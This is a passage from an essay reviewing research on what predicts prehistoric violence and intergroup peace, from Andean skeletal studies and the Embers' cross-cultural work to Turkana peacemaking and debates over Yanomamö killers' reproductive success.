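The largest of these studies, *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* (McCool, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), used records of head and face injuries in 7,983 adults from the Central Andes. (The introduction gives 7,893, probably a misprint, since the subtotals add up to 7,983.) Of these adults, 1,699 (21.3%) had injuries that looked like the result of violence. The rate was 17.6% on the coast and 24.2% inland.

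The researchers expected peace to last longer under four conditions:

- Food is abundant, so people have little reason to seize it or defend it.
- The climate is stable, so people's usual ways of getting food keep working.
- Population is low, so there is more for each person.
- A state or empire is strong enough to suppress feuds.

Their fifth prediction was that these conditions would interact. For example, an unstable climate might do more harm in a crowded valley than in an empty one.

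Estimates of temperature and rainfall within 20 kilometers of each site came from a climate simulation. The frequency of El Niño events, which bring sudden heavy rain to the desert coast, came from a lake sediment core. The number of radiocarbon dates served as the measure of population, on the assumption that larger populations leave more material to date. Political organization had three levels: no state, a state, or the Inca empire.

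Nobody had radiocarbon-dated the individual skeletons, so a person might have lived in any of several centuries. The researchers therefore drew possible conditions for each person at random 1,000 times and fitted a new model to each set of draws, separately for the coast and inland. Each model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether rainfall was above a certain level, and the forest combines the trees' estimates of the chance that a person had no injury. Random forests can detect tipping points and combinations of conditions that simpler models would miss.

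The table shows how far the estimated chance of having no injury varied across the range of each condition.

| Condition | Coast | Inland |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature on land | 67–84% | 67–82% |
| Sea temperature | 75–84% | not used |
| Average rainfall | 80–85% | 65–77% |
| Variation in temperature | not used | 72–77% |
| Frequency of El Niño events | 80–85% | 75–78% |
| Population | 70–82.5% | 67–80% |
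| Political organization | 82% throughout | 71–72% |

Injuries were more common in both regions when population was high, although some early population growth inland seems to have coincided with fewer injuries. States and empires made almost no difference. Abundance had roughly the opposite of the predicted effect. Cold seas off Peru carry more nutrients for marine life and rain helps crops, but coastal people had the fewest injuries when the sea was warm and rainfall was low. People inland also had the fewest injuries in dry conditions. These conditions were also the most stable in each region, so McCool and colleagues conclude that climate stability matters more than abundance.

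That conclusion is partly indirect. Average rainfall was so closely correlated with variation in rainfall that the researchers left the variation out of their models, and they left out temperature variation on the coast for the same reason. Average rainfall therefore represented both how productive the land was and how unstable the climate was. The more direct measures of instability that remained, El Niño frequency and inland temperature variation, changed the chance of having no injury by only three to five percentage points. The temperature measure also describes differences between places within 20 kilometers of a site, rather than differences between good and bad years. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that abundance did not bring peace than it gives that stability did.

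The models also have modest predictive power. Their AUC averaged 0.67 for the coastal models and 0.69 for the inland ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The AUC measures how often a model gives the injured person the higher chance of injury when one injured and one uninjured person are picked at random. It is a better test than accuracy here because always guessing "no injury" would be right for 79% of the people.

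A lack of injuries is also an imperfect measure of peace. McCool and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people cooperated willingly or a stronger power kept them from fighting. Some injuries may have come from fights between neighbors or relatives. The database also excludes massacre deposits and sacrifice victims, so it could miss some state violence.

### Fear of future shortages

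Carol and Melvin Ember had reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty three decades earlier, using ethnographies rather than skeletal remains. In *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), they proposed that people go to war mainly because they fear nature and, partly as a result, fear one another.

The Embers began with 186 mostly preindustrial societies. Two coders independently rated how often each society fought and whether droughts, floods or pests threatened to destroy its food without warning. The Embers generally left out societies that outsiders had pacified, since these might still have had reasons to fight. Their review of the results, *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004), reports a correlation of 0.71 between the threat of such disasters and the frequency of war in societies without a state. A weaker predictor was whether parents taught children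 to mistrust others, for example by warning them about witches. Together the two accounted for 50% of the variation in war frequency across the whole sample and 67% in societies without a state.

Societies that expected a few lean months every year fought no more often than others once the Embers took other factors into account. But societies that remembered unpredictable shortages, and had not suffered one during the 25 years under study, fought about as often as those that had. The winners almost always took land or other resources, even if they were not short of anything at the time. The Embers therefore think people go to war to protect themselves against disasters they expect but cannot predict.

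This result may be somewhat exaggerated. The Embers chose to compare "some threat" with "no threat" after seeing that their original, finer scale did not have a steady relationship with war. War could also cause mistrust, since people whose neighbors raid them have good reason to warn their children. Carol Ember has since described a comparison of about 40 cultures in eastern Africa that generally supports the link between unpredictable resources and frequent war, but states and stateless societies generally showed opposite results.

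The Embers also looked at whether raising boys to be aggressive leads to war. Societies that fought more did train boys to be more aggressive, but the training seems to have followed the fighting. It was less common in 23 pacified societies, where outsiders had stopped the fighting, than in 94 others. Among pacified societies, it was less common in those pacified more than ten years before they were described. Both differences were only just statistically significant, but they suggest that parents stop training boys to be aggressive when warriors are no longer needed.

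### Poor land and rich land

The Embers' theory concerns food supplies that fail without warning. In *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California*, Allen, Bettinger and colleagues (2016) instead tested whether violence was more common where land was poor. They grouped records of about 3,940 burials from 127 sites by the territories of 19 language groups. The burials dated from roughly the last 1,500 years before European contact. The researchers estimated how productive each territory was from satellite measurements of present-day plant growth, assuming that the ranking of territories had not changed since the time of the burials.

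Injuries from arrows and other sharp weapons were more common where the land was less productive. Productivity by itself accounted for about 30% of the variation between territories. Political leadership and organization also seemed to matter, but neither was a significant predictor once the researchers included productivity. Blunt-force head injuries had no clear relationship with productivity or politics. They probably came from a different kind of fight, since only 24% dated from around the time of death, compared with 94% of the sharp-force injuries.

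Allen and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of poor land. People there may run out of food more often, which makes them more likely to enter a neighbor's territory and less willing to tolerate theft. Alternatively, people may spread out until those on poor land eat as well as everyone else. Those on poor land would then have larger territories, vaguer borders and less contact with their neighbors, so they would more often misjudge how the neighbors would react to a trespasser. In that case, the violence would come less from hunger than from the lack of information that Fearon blames for some wars.

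The study is a weaker test of whether political complexity matters, because none of the 19 groups had a state and nearly all had a single leader, with or without assistants or a formal council.

The link between poor land and violence, however, depends on how people get their food. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* (McCool, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) compared 53 populations around the world. Among farmers, violence was most common where land was poor and good patches were scattered. Among foragers, and to a lesser extent people who combined foraging with gardening, it was most common where land was rich and uniform. The productivity and patchiness of the land explained only 8% of the variation in violence when the researchers treated all the populations alike, but 34% when they let the effects differ by way of life.

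They suggest that farmers fight over stored wealth, which is most valuable where food is scarce. Mobile foragers have little to steal, so they fight more directly for status, allies or mates, and abundant food gives them the energy to fight. The foragers of central California stored food and treated it as private property, which would explain why they resembled farmers.

This explanation is plausible but has not been strongly tested. The researchers measured violence among farmers mostly from injured skeletons, and violence among foragers and gardeners from ethnographers' reports of killings. They argue that each measure can still show how violence varies with the environment, even if the two cannot show which group is more violent. But comparing farmers with foragers still largely means comparing two kinds of evidence, and 53 populations is a small sample for estimating so many separate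 effects.

### Long records from Chile and Japan

On the Atacama Desert coast of northern Chile, people lived by fishing, hunting and gathering for about 10,000 years. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* (Standen, Santoro and colleagues, 2023) examined 288 adults from 20 burial sites. Of those who lived between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago, 25% (34 of 136) had injuries from violence. Between 3,000 and 1,500 years ago the share was 21% (17 of 82), but the share of adults with apparently fatal injuries rose from 2% to 7%. Violence then remained about as common and as deadly until about AD 1450, although by then these people had formed small chiefdoms.

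About a fifth of the bodies still had some soft tissue, which revealed wounds that would not have been visible on bones alone. One man had a complete harpoon inside his chest. The researchers also measured strontium in teeth and bones, which can show whether a person came from elsewhere. Few of these people did, so most of the violence was probably between or within local groups.

Standen and colleagues suggest that the lack of a central authority and competition for the same resources may have kept violence going. However, their samples are too small to show that the rate of violence stayed constant. Only four of the 288 adults date from before 8,000 years ago. Between the first two periods, the true rate could have changed by anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of 7. The increase in deadliness is based on nine deaths.

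Prehistoric Japan seems to have been far less violent. *Violence in the prehistoric period of Japan* (Nakao, Tamura and colleagues, 2016) uses published lists of human remains from the Jomon period, when people in Japan lived mainly by hunting and gathering. The remains date from about 10,000 to 800 BC, and only 23 of roughly 2,580 individuals (0.9%) had injuries from violence. Counting only adults from sites with at least ten individuals, which makes the figure comparable with Bowles's, raises it to 1.8%. Earlier estimates for prehistoric and recent hunter-gatherers elsewhere averaged 12% to 14%. The injured Jomon individuals were also widely scattered in space and time, with no clusters that would suggest large-scale fighting.

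Even if only a third of fatal wounds left marks on bone, the Jomon figure would still be about 5.4%. The Jomon data are therefore good evidence that hunter-gatherers could go thousands of years with little violence. But Nakao and colleagues had no data on the conditions that might have promoted or prevented war, so their study does not explain why there was so little violence.

Violence increased in the Yayoi period that followed, when immigrants from Korea brought wet-rice farming and new weapons. Injuries appear on 100 of 3,298 Yayoi remains, or 3.0%. *Population pressure and prehistoric violence in the Yayoi period of Japan* (Nakagawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2021) tested whether crowding could explain violence in northern Kyushu between about 350 BC and AD 30. The researchers estimated population pressure in six areas by dividing the number of burials per year by the area of farmland.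 They could roughly date the burials from the shapes of the large jars that held the dead. In their main model, the odds of injury were about 1.6 times as high for each one-unit increase in this index of population pressure (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.2).

The result depends heavily on one area, the Mikuni Hills, which had the highest population pressure and 38 of the 47 injured people. The central Tsukushi Plain had the second-highest pressure but only four injured people among 2,965 jar burials. In some of the researchers' other models, the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers also measured violence as injured people per jar, so an area where bones survived better would look more violent.

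In the Mikuni Hills, the share of burials with injuries rose from 0.2% to 1.5% and then fell to 0.4% within about 380 years. The counts behind these percentages are small, but if the changes were real, they probably happened too quickly for inherited aggressiveness to explain them.

### Collective liability

Shortages and crowding give people reasons to fight, but they do not explain how a quarrel between two people becomes a war between two groups. In *Warless Societies and the Origin of War* (2000), the anthropologist Raymond Kelly argued that war depends on a principle he called social substitutability, under which people may kill any member of a group for what another member did.

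Suppose a man kills someone from a neighboring band. If only the killer is liable, the victim's relatives have one legitimate target, who knows they are coming. Once they kill him, the matter can end. If everyone in his band is liable, the relatives can ambush whoever is easiest to reach. That person has probably killed nobody, so the new victim's relatives now have a grievance too. Everyone in the first victim's band is then a possible target.

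Kelly linked collective liability to social organization. In societies with only families and loose local bands, people tend to treat a killing as a personal wrong. Where people belong to clans or lineages, they are more likely to treat it as an injury by one group to another. Fry and Söderberg's count of killings among mobile foragers fits this idea, since personal disputes and revenge on particular killers far outnumbered feuds between families. But if war means attacking people because of their group membership, it requires something like collective liability by definition, so evidence could refute only Kelly's claim about which societies have collective liability.

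Skeletons are little help here, because an injury rarely shows why the attacker chose that victim. The Embers found no support for a related idea, that war within a society is more common where related men live close together. However, men can live near their relatives without being held liable for what those relatives do.

*Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) compares which enemies 73 societies killed in war. In 33 of them, warriors at least sometimes killed enemies of every age and both sexes. More complex societies were not clearly more or less likely to do this. All 73 societies fought wars, so the comparison cannot show whether peaceful societies lack collective liability. Some of the societies did limit whom warriors could kill. Among the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea, for example, warriors were not supposed to kill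 women, children, the wounded or members of uninvolved clans.

### Where the findings conflict

Studies of California and the Andes seem to conflict on whether scarcity predicts violence. Violence was more common on poor land in California, but in the Andes it was more common in wetter conditions, which are usually better for crops. Part of the difference may come from the types of injury the researchers counted. Almost all the Andean injuries were from blunt force, and in California blunt-force injuries had no clear relationship with how productive the land was.

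The two teams also measured different kinds of hardship. Allen and colleagues knew how productive each territory was on average, but not how often its food supply failed. The Embers had ratings for both regular and unpredictable shortages, and only the unpredictable kind predicted war. Poor land in California may have led to violence because food ran out unexpectedly more often there, which would make the two findings compatible, but Allen and colleagues did not test this.

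Different measures are less likely to explain why mobile foragers were most violent on rich land. If the 2022 study by McCool and colleagues is right, the effect of scarcity depends on whether neighbors have anything worth taking. A group whose harvest fails may raid neighbors with full granaries, but not neighbors who have eaten everything they gathered.

Unpredictable shortages and crowding have the most consistent support as causes of violence. The evidence on shortages comes from the Embers' worldwide sample, eastern Africa and, less directly, the Andes, and the evidence on crowding comes from the Andes and Japan, where researchers estimated population in very different ways. Standen and colleagues thought that early violence on the Atacama coast did not depend on population, but they inferred this because the violence seemed constant over time. Both conditions intensify competition,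 so these findings partly support the view that competition leads to conflict. But they concern how often people fought, and someone with no unusual inclination to fight might still join a raid when food is uncertain and neighbors are close.

Political complexity had little or no independent effect in the Andes, California or the Embers' sample. But the question is not settled. Snyder and Arkush reported in 2024 that political organization does predict violence in the Andean record, and Arkush also worked on the 2025 study. One difficulty is that a state can suppress feuds among its subjects while fighting larger wars on its borders, and a single complexity score could hide both effects.

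How people make decisions may matter more than how many levels of government they have. With the political scientist Bruce Russett, the Embers found less war within societies where more adults took part in community decisions and could remove leaders peacefully. Communities staying together after political disputes was an even stronger predictor of less war. In Hunt and colleagues' model, giving followers a say makes groups less aggressive when leaders gain more from fighting than followers do, which is one possible reason participation helps.

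## How groups live side by side without war

A society may have no wars because it has nobody within reach to fight, because a stronger neighbor would crush it, or because a government punishes raiders. Neighbors of roughly equal strength may also settle disputes before anyone raids. Ethnographers have called all these societies peaceful, but only peace between near equals is direct evidence that rivals can compete without fighting.

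### Nobody within reach

Polynesia offers a broader test of isolation than the Copper Inuit, who are an extreme case. In *Conditions and Mechanisms for Peace in Precontact Polynesia* (2008), Stephen Younger compared 35 islands whose populations at European contact ranged from 124 on Nukuoro to about 100,000 in Hawaii. According to Peaceful Societies, a website that reviewed the study, islands with fewer than 1,000 people were much less violent than larger ones. Seven of the eight small islands that lay more than 100 kilometers from their neighbors were relatively peaceful. People could canoe that far in a day, but it was a long way to take a war party.

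The large islands, where communities could fight others on the same island, were isolated too but not peaceful. The small islands also had weaker chiefs and more evenly distributed food, so it is hard to tell how much isolation contributed to their peace. They were more densely populated than the large ones, which suggests that crowding matters less when there is no second community to fight. We can therefore learn from the small islands how a few hundred people can get along, but little about relations between groups.

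A reputation for peacefulness can be wrong. Many accounts describe the people of the Caroline Islands in the western Pacific as nonviolent. In *A Not So Perfect Peace*, Betzig and Wichimai reconstructed the history of one of these islands, Ifaluk, from early ethnographies and islanders' recollections, and found that it had been violent in many respects.

### Fear of a stronger neighbor

The Semai of Malaysia teach their children to fear strangers. Traditions of Conflict's *The sad and violent history of 'peaceful societies'* quotes sources describing how the more powerful Malays dominated and enslaved the Semai for centuries. An ethnographer whom Glowacki cites reports that the Semai usually see no point in fighting back, since they would only get hurt again, but resisted violently when they had a good chance.

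Glowacki also cites the anthropologist Jürg Helbling, who argues that most small-scale societies without war are "enclaves", weak groups that have retreated into forests or mountains. Many standard examples of peaceful peoples, including the Mbuti, the Hadza and the !Kung, live among more powerful neighbors. Helbling explains other cases differently. In *War and peace among the Australian Aborigines*, he argues that mobile hunter-gatherers have blood vengeance but no war, whereas settled fishermen have both feuds and war.

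Fear of the Malays explains well why the Semai rarely attack Malays, but it is weaker at explaining peace among the weak groups, since they could still raid one another. Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021), in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, count the indigenous peoples of the Malay Peninsula as a cluster of societies that do not make war on each other. A shared enemy may have helped, but it cannot have been enough, because many peoples with a common enemy have kept fighting among themselves.

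### Pacification by a state

Outsiders have sometimes ended wars that the people fighting wanted to stop but could not. Among the Waorani, hostile groups invited each other to drinking feasts and pledged to end their feuds, but hotheads often ambushed the guests on their way home. After missionaries arrived, one Waorani band gave up generations of raiding within months. Inherited aggressiveness could not have changed that quickly, so the change fits better with Fearon's argument that two sides may keep fighting because neither can trust the other's promises.

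Glowacki finds that contact with a state can increase violence at first but has usually reduced fighting between tribes sharply. States punish raiders, set up courts and offer young men other ways to gain status, such as preaching for a mission. They also bring goods that people do not want to lose. One man recalled that the Enga of Papua New Guinea stopped fighting so that the Australians would keep supplying beads, salt and steel axes.

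In *Conclusion*, Helbling and Schwoerer compare seven cases of pacification. Peace lasted longer where states mainly rewarded groups for stopping, protected them from groups that were still fighting, used force sparingly, and quickly set up effective ways to settle disputes. Without protection, a group that disarmed first would be an easy target.

Some of these societies may have been pacified without being at peace, since Glowacki's definition of peace excludes relationships that depend on threats. A government's presence also does not fully explain why some groups fight and others do not. Rumsey (2009) describes two tribes in the western Nebilyer Valley of Papua New Guinea, the Kopia and the Kubuka, that did not take part in lethal warfare between about 1950 and 2005. Over the same period, fighting in the central part of the valley killed more than a hundred people.

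### How the Turkana keep peace among themselves

More than a million Turkana herd cattle, camels and other livestock in the dry savanna of northwest Kenya. They belong to 18 territorial sections, each with its own grazing land. *Group-structured cultural selection can explain both war and peace* (Mathew and Zefferman, 2024), a commentary on Glowacki's article, reports that these sections live in peace although guns are everywhere and raiding could be profitable. People often marry and trade across section boundaries, and elders frequently negotiate to share pasture in the dry season.

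The Turkana are often at war with neighboring peoples such as the Toposa, and their norms reward men for killing outsiders. In the area where Mathew and Zefferman work, fighting with other groups causes about half of the deaths among adult men, and about 40% of the men they studied had visible bullet scars. A general disposition to fight cannot explain why the same men raid one set of neighbors and marry into another. Kenya's government is probably not the main explanation either, since it has not stopped the raids on outsiders.

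Suppose that a young man steals goats from a neighboring section. Glowacki's account of herders in the region suggests how people could keep the theft from starting a war:

1. The owners have to decide whether they are dealing with one thief or a hostile section. If they know that the thief's own people forbid such thefts, they have less reason to blame everyone in his section.
2. The thief's side punishes him. Herding societies often have age-sets, groups of men who came of age together. The other men in his age-set have a reason to discipline him because his theft damages their reputation too.
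3. Elders from the two sections agree on compensation, usually in livestock. They already know each other from negotiations over pasture.
4. If they fail to agree, people on both sides could lose trading partners, potential spouses and access to pasture in a drought.

Punishment can be severe. When about 150 young Daasanach herders planned an attack, the other age-sets beat the youngest of them with sticks until they gave up the plan. The Daasanach have also killed the livestock of people who disturbed the peace.

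Compensation alone may do little to deter raiders. In the earlier example, a raider gained 5 from a raid, while each of the 500 people in his group lost 0.1. If the group pays the victims 50 and everyone contributes equally, the raider pays only 0.1. This may satisfy the victims, but raiding is still profitable for him. If elders instead fine him 10 and collect it half the time, he loses 0.1 on average, so he does slightly better by staying home.

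Hsuan-Che Huang, another commentator, doubts that peace needs such harsh penalties and argues that ostracism can work at least as well. Glowacki agrees that reputation matters but replies that herders discussing raids seemed more concerned about losing material support, especially livestock.

### How the Enga settle a killing

A killing is harder to settle than a theft because a group can return stolen goats but not a dead relative. The victim's relatives may also feel strong pressure to take revenge, even if they would prefer not to.

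Among the Enga, two warring sides can turn to a third group. Such a group can broker peace because it is allied with both of them, Helbling notes in *Figurationen des Dritten in Konfliktverläufen*. Compensation comes next, and because blame often falls on the killer's whole group, many people contribute. This gives them a reason to restrain the next man who wants to fight. For one Enga death payment, people slaughtered about 100 pigs and handed out money. A large payment also helps convince the victim's relatives that the killer's group wants good relations. The relatives then have to accept the payment as enough. If they take revenge instead, both sides risk more deaths and lose opportunities for trade and marriage.

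Such negotiations often fail. The Wanggulam of New Guinea had no intermediaries to help the two sides agree on a payment, and their ethnographer thought it almost impossible for them to settle quarrels. The Kalinga of the Philippines had formal peacemakers, but a victim's relatives were rarely satisfied with payment and often killed someone in return.

Some groups have even killed or given up their own members to prove that they want peace. Members of a Curripaco lineage in South America executed a relative who had killed someone, because they preferred this to a series of revenge killings. An elder of the Arbore in Ethiopia said that his people had made peace by letting their enemies kill two Arbore, and that he had handed over one of the two himself.

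People other than allies and elders can also mediate. During a battle in Papua New Guinea, members of a women's club walked between the two sides and offered the men food, money, cigarettes and soft drinks to put down their weapons. People associated the club with business and government law, which they saw as powerful but impartial.

### Peace between separate peoples

Turkana sections share a language and an identity. Glowacki finds peace within such societies less puzzling than peace between separate peoples, because shared membership aligns people's interests and makes their behavior easier to police.

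The ten tribes of the Upper Xingu basin in Brazil do not make war on one another, even though they belong to four different language groups. The anthropologist Thomas Gregor attributes this peace to intermarriage, shared ceremonies, dependence on each other for trade, and the strong antiwar values the tribes teach each new generation. The tribes were already at peace when the first ethnographers arrived, so we probably cannot find out how the peace began.

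More is known about how the Iroquois made peace, although part of the story is legend. The Seneca, Cayuga, Onondaga, Oneida and Mohawk of northeastern North America had fought a long series of wars and feuds. According to tradition, a prophet named Deganawidah persuaded them to live together like five families in one longhouse. They kept their tribal councils and added a Council of Chiefs, which managed conflicts through discussion and consensus. Each meeting began with a recitation of Deganawidah's story. Fry and colleagues report that the Iroquois League lasted more than 300 years and that its members stopped making war on one another.

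The five peoples hardly traded with each other while they were fighting, and trade grew only after they formed the League. Trade may have helped preserve the peace, but it cannot have created it.

### What peace systems have in common

Fry and colleagues use the term "peace system" for a cluster of neighboring societies that do not make war on each other. They found 16 well-documented examples, including the Upper Xingu tribes, the Iroquois League, the Nordic countries and the European Union. For comparison, they randomly chose 30 societies from a standard sample of the world's cultures. They scored each case from 1 (none) to 4 (strong or many) on eight features they expected to promote peace.

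| Feature | Peace systems | Comparison societies |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and values against war | 3.67 | 2.84 |
| Shared identity | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Peace leadership | 3.05 | 2.61 |
| Social and economic ties | 3.03 | 2.49 |
| Dependence on one another | 3.01 | 2.33 |
| Myths, rituals and symbols of peace | 2.99 | 2.50 |
| Shared institutions | 2.91 | 2.47 |
| Nonviolent conflict management | 2.78 | 2.55 |

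Six of the eight differences were statistically significant. The exceptions were shared institutions and conflict management. A random forest, the method McCool and colleagues used in the Andes, ranked norms against war as the most useful factor for telling the two kinds of society apart, with an importance score of 0.213. Peace rituals came next at 0.110, followed by values against war at 0.095 and dependence on one another for security at 0.094.

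The Turkana and Enga cases depend heavily on conflict management, yet the result for it was weak. This may be because societies at war often have mediators and compensation payments too, and because 46 cases are too few to detect small differences reliably.

The result for norms is weaker evidence than it looks. People who have lived in peace for generations may come to disapprove of war, so the norms could be a consequence of the peace. The researchers also took the eight features partly from earlier studies of the Upper Xingu, the Iroquois and the European Union, then included those three among the cases used to test the features. They compiled a separate bibliography for each peace system but used only a standard list of ethnographies for the comparison societies, so they may have found more about peace in the peace systems because their sources discussed it more.

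The definition is also broad enough to include the United States since 1865, although a federal army backs the peace between the states. *Anthropological insights for creating non‐warring social systems* (Fry, 2009) treated Aboriginal Australians as a peace system, but Bowles's estimates suggest that war was a common cause of death among the Murngin of northern Australia. The 2021 study refers more narrowly to the peoples of the Great Western Desert.

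Among the systems whose origins Fry and colleagues consider, a common enemy often brought the members together, as fear of Austrian domination did in Italy. A shared identity seems to have developed gradually afterward, and economic dependence usually grew once there was peace. The European Union is an exception, because its founders tied their countries' economies together to prevent another war.

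### Peace institutions and larger wars

A common enemy can lead groups to make peace with one another and fight outsiders together. Glowacki argues that the institutions that make peace possible also enable larger wars. Leaders who can restrain young men can also send them to fight, and a shared identity can turn a quarrel between two individuals into a conflict between their groups. Mobile hunter-gatherers usually lack strong institutions of this kind, so they find it hard to end conflicts, but their wars also tend to be less deadly than those of farmers and herders.

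Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 Turkana raids and found that several hundred warriors often took part, most of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions. The Turkana sustain these dangerous raids partly by punishing men who do not do their share. The Iroquois League ended war among its members, who went on to fight devastating wars against the Huron and other outsiders in the seventeenth century. Enga leaders known as Big Men have sometimes used war to stop neighbors from getting ahead, by burning their schools, stores and coffee gardens.

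Mathew and Zefferman think Glowacki greatly understates how common peace is because he pays too little attention to peace within large societies such as the Turkana. They also ask why people need new norms to prevent war when they could drop the norms that reward it. They think norms spread when they help groups succeed, so norms that favor trade can spread in one place and norms that favor raiding in another. They expect more peace between groups with similar cultures and more war between groups with different ones, and research among herders in northwest Kenya found this pattern. The Upper Xingu tribes live in peace with each other despite speaking different languages, although their shared ceremonies may make their cultures more similar than their languages suggest.

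Glowacki replies that dropping norms that reward war would not be enough. A man can still gain livestock or revenge from a safe ambush, and chimpanzees raid without any norms. This is a good answer for small raids, but it is less convincing for raids by hundreds of Turkana warriors, who face a substantial risk of death and need punishment to keep them fighting.

Hames (2024) worries in *Impediments to peace* that even good institutions may fail when resources are too scarce. Parts of highland New Guinea are so crowded that farmers may have reached the limit of what their methods can produce. An earlier comparison of 26 New Guinea societies found more war where population was denser. Language differences can be another obstacle. In lowland South America, conflicts between peoples with different languages killed an average of 10 people, compared with 3.7 in conflicts within one people. Glowacki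 accepts that a shared language may make negotiation easier, but points out that people who share one may also meet more often and have older grudges.

Hames also sees a conflict between generations. Older men who became respected by fighting may tell younger men to keep the peace, which denies them the same route to status. The younger men may be less willing to obey if they have no peaceful way to gain status.

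### Peace needs upkeep

The Turkana sections and the Upper Xingu tribes refute the claim that competing neighbors must fight. The Turkana sections are the stronger evidence, because they are armed, need the same pasture and include many experienced fighters. But both examples are consistent with the weaker claim that groups end up at war unless somebody prevents it, since people in each case work to keep the peace.

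The violence between the Hamar and the Daasanach in 2011 shows that even repeated peacemaking may not be enough. An Ethiopian organization held a peace meeting in the spring, and the government arranged another in August. The two groups buried weapons, and their elders agreed that anyone who caused trouble should be punished. At a third meeting, about a week later, they slaughtered sheep and buried the intestines to show that they had no hunger for revenge.

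At a fourth meeting, in early September, the dispute over land became so heated that young Hamar men picked up their rifles, and officials had to calm them down. Later that month, a Daasanach man shot and killed a Hamar herder and fled into the forest. A government official had announced in August that offenders would go to prison and their communities would not pay compensation in livestock. This may have made revenge more likely, because the dead man's family would have received no cattle even if the killer had been imprisoned, and he had escaped.

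## Whether war bred aggressive people

Peace may take constant work because evolution made people aggressive, or because a safe ambush would tempt almost anyone. The analogy between humans and AI agents depends on the first explanation, and frequent war is not enough to establish it. Children must also have inherited a readiness to attack from their parents, and people with this readiness must have left more descendants than those without it. If war killed timid and aggressive people at the same rate, and neither group gained from it, the next generation would be no more aggressive than the last.

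Several anthropologists have tested whether attackers leave more descendants by counting the wives and children of warriors.

### Killers and their children among the Yanomamö

The Yanomamö live in the forests of southern Venezuela and northern Brazil. Napoleon Chagnon, in *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), described 12 villages where violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men. A Yanomamö man who takes part in a killing goes through a purification ritual and becomes known as an *unokai*, so Chagnon could identify killers. He compared 137 living unokais with 243 other men. The unokais averaged 1.63 wives and 4.91 children, while the other men averaged 0.63 wives and 1.59 children.

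Much of this threefold difference in number of children comes from age. More than half of the unokais were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men.

| Age | Unokais | Average children | Other men | Average children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.83 | 61 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 6.99 | 46 | 4.19 |

If the other men had the same mix of ages as the unokais, they would average about 3.0 children, and the unokais would have only 1.6 times as many. *History, Explanation, and War among the Yanomami* (Ferguson 2015) gets almost the same ratio by leaving out men under 25 and weighting the other age groups by size.

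Ferguson thinks the remaining advantage is also misleading, partly because the unokais included the village headmen, who usually have several wives. When Chagnon removed the 13 headmen, the advantage remained statistically significant except among men aged 31 to 40. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* argues that removing them was unnecessary, because if a man must kill to become a headman, his extra wives are part of what he gained by killing.

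Age can also distort the comparison within each age group, since a man of 39 has had more time to kill and to have children than a man of 31. Fry, quoted on the blog Natural Born Nonkillers, calculates that correcting for age alone removes 56% of the advantage Chagnon reported. Ferguson takes 80% as a middle value for Fry's corrections for age and headmanship, reduces the 61% advantage that remains within age groups by that share, and gets about 13%. Fry's percentages apply to Chagnon's original figures, so Ferguson appears to correct for age twice, and 13% is probably too low.

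A harder problem is that Chagnon counted only the children of living men. If unokais (men who have killed) tend to die young, leaving out the dead overstates how much killing increases a man's number of children. Chagnon doubted that they do, because most of the victims in 15 recent killings were women or men under 30, who had probably not killed anyone. Ferguson replies that six of eight known war leaders died in war. He also quotes the Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa, who recalls that raiders aimed above all at men who had already killed.

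Suppose that every unokai either lives past 40 and has 6.99 children or dies in his thirties with 2.83, while all other men live past 40 and have 4.19. About two thirds of the unokais would have to die in their thirties for unokais to average no more children than other men. If surviving unokais had only 13% more children than other men, that share would fall to 29%. Traditions of Conflict reports no known adequate test of how many unokais die young.

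Even if killers did have more children, that would not show that sons inherit a readiness to kill. Among men aged 25 or older, 44% were unokais. If killers had 1.6 times as many sons as other men, and every son took after his father, killers would make up 56% of the next generation and 99% after ten generations. Most Yanomamö men had not killed anyone, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Sons may not reliably take after their fathers, killers' lifetime advantage may be smaller than assumed or recent, or killing may give less of an advantage as killers become more common, as in the Hawk-Dove game.

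Eight of the 11 men who had taken part in ten or more killings came from one village of 164 people. Nearly everyone there was related, so shared genes could explain this, but so could shared enemies or upbringing. Chagnon thought unokais tended to be ambitious, hardworking and protective of their relatives, and any of these qualities could have helped them marry.

### Raiders among the Waorani and the Nyangatom

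The Waorani of Ecuador had a reputation for being even more violent than the Yanomamö, but their most aggressive men did not have the same reproductive advantage. Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl* summarizes a 2009 study in which Stephen Beckerman and colleagues compared the family and raiding histories of 95 men from 23 settlements. Aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age.

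The researchers suggest that Yanomamö wars had quiet periods in which warriors could marry and raise families, whereas the Waorani kept fighting and sometimes avenged killings from their grandparents' time. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, two men joined or provoked the vast majority of Waorani raids before others killed them in revenge. If aggressiveness was even partly heritable, war among the Waorani probably selected against it.

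In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population* (2015), Glowacki and Wrangham studied 120 men of the Nyangatom, who herd livestock along Ethiopia's border with South Sudan. The 91 younger men had gone on an average of about three stealth raids each in three years, and those who raided more did not have more wives or children. But among the 29 elders, the 11 whom other elders remembered as prolific raiders had more wives and children than the rest. Each additional wife was associated with about three times the odds of having been a prolific raider, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.06 to 12.9. Leaders of the more dangerous battle raids had no clear advantage over other elders.

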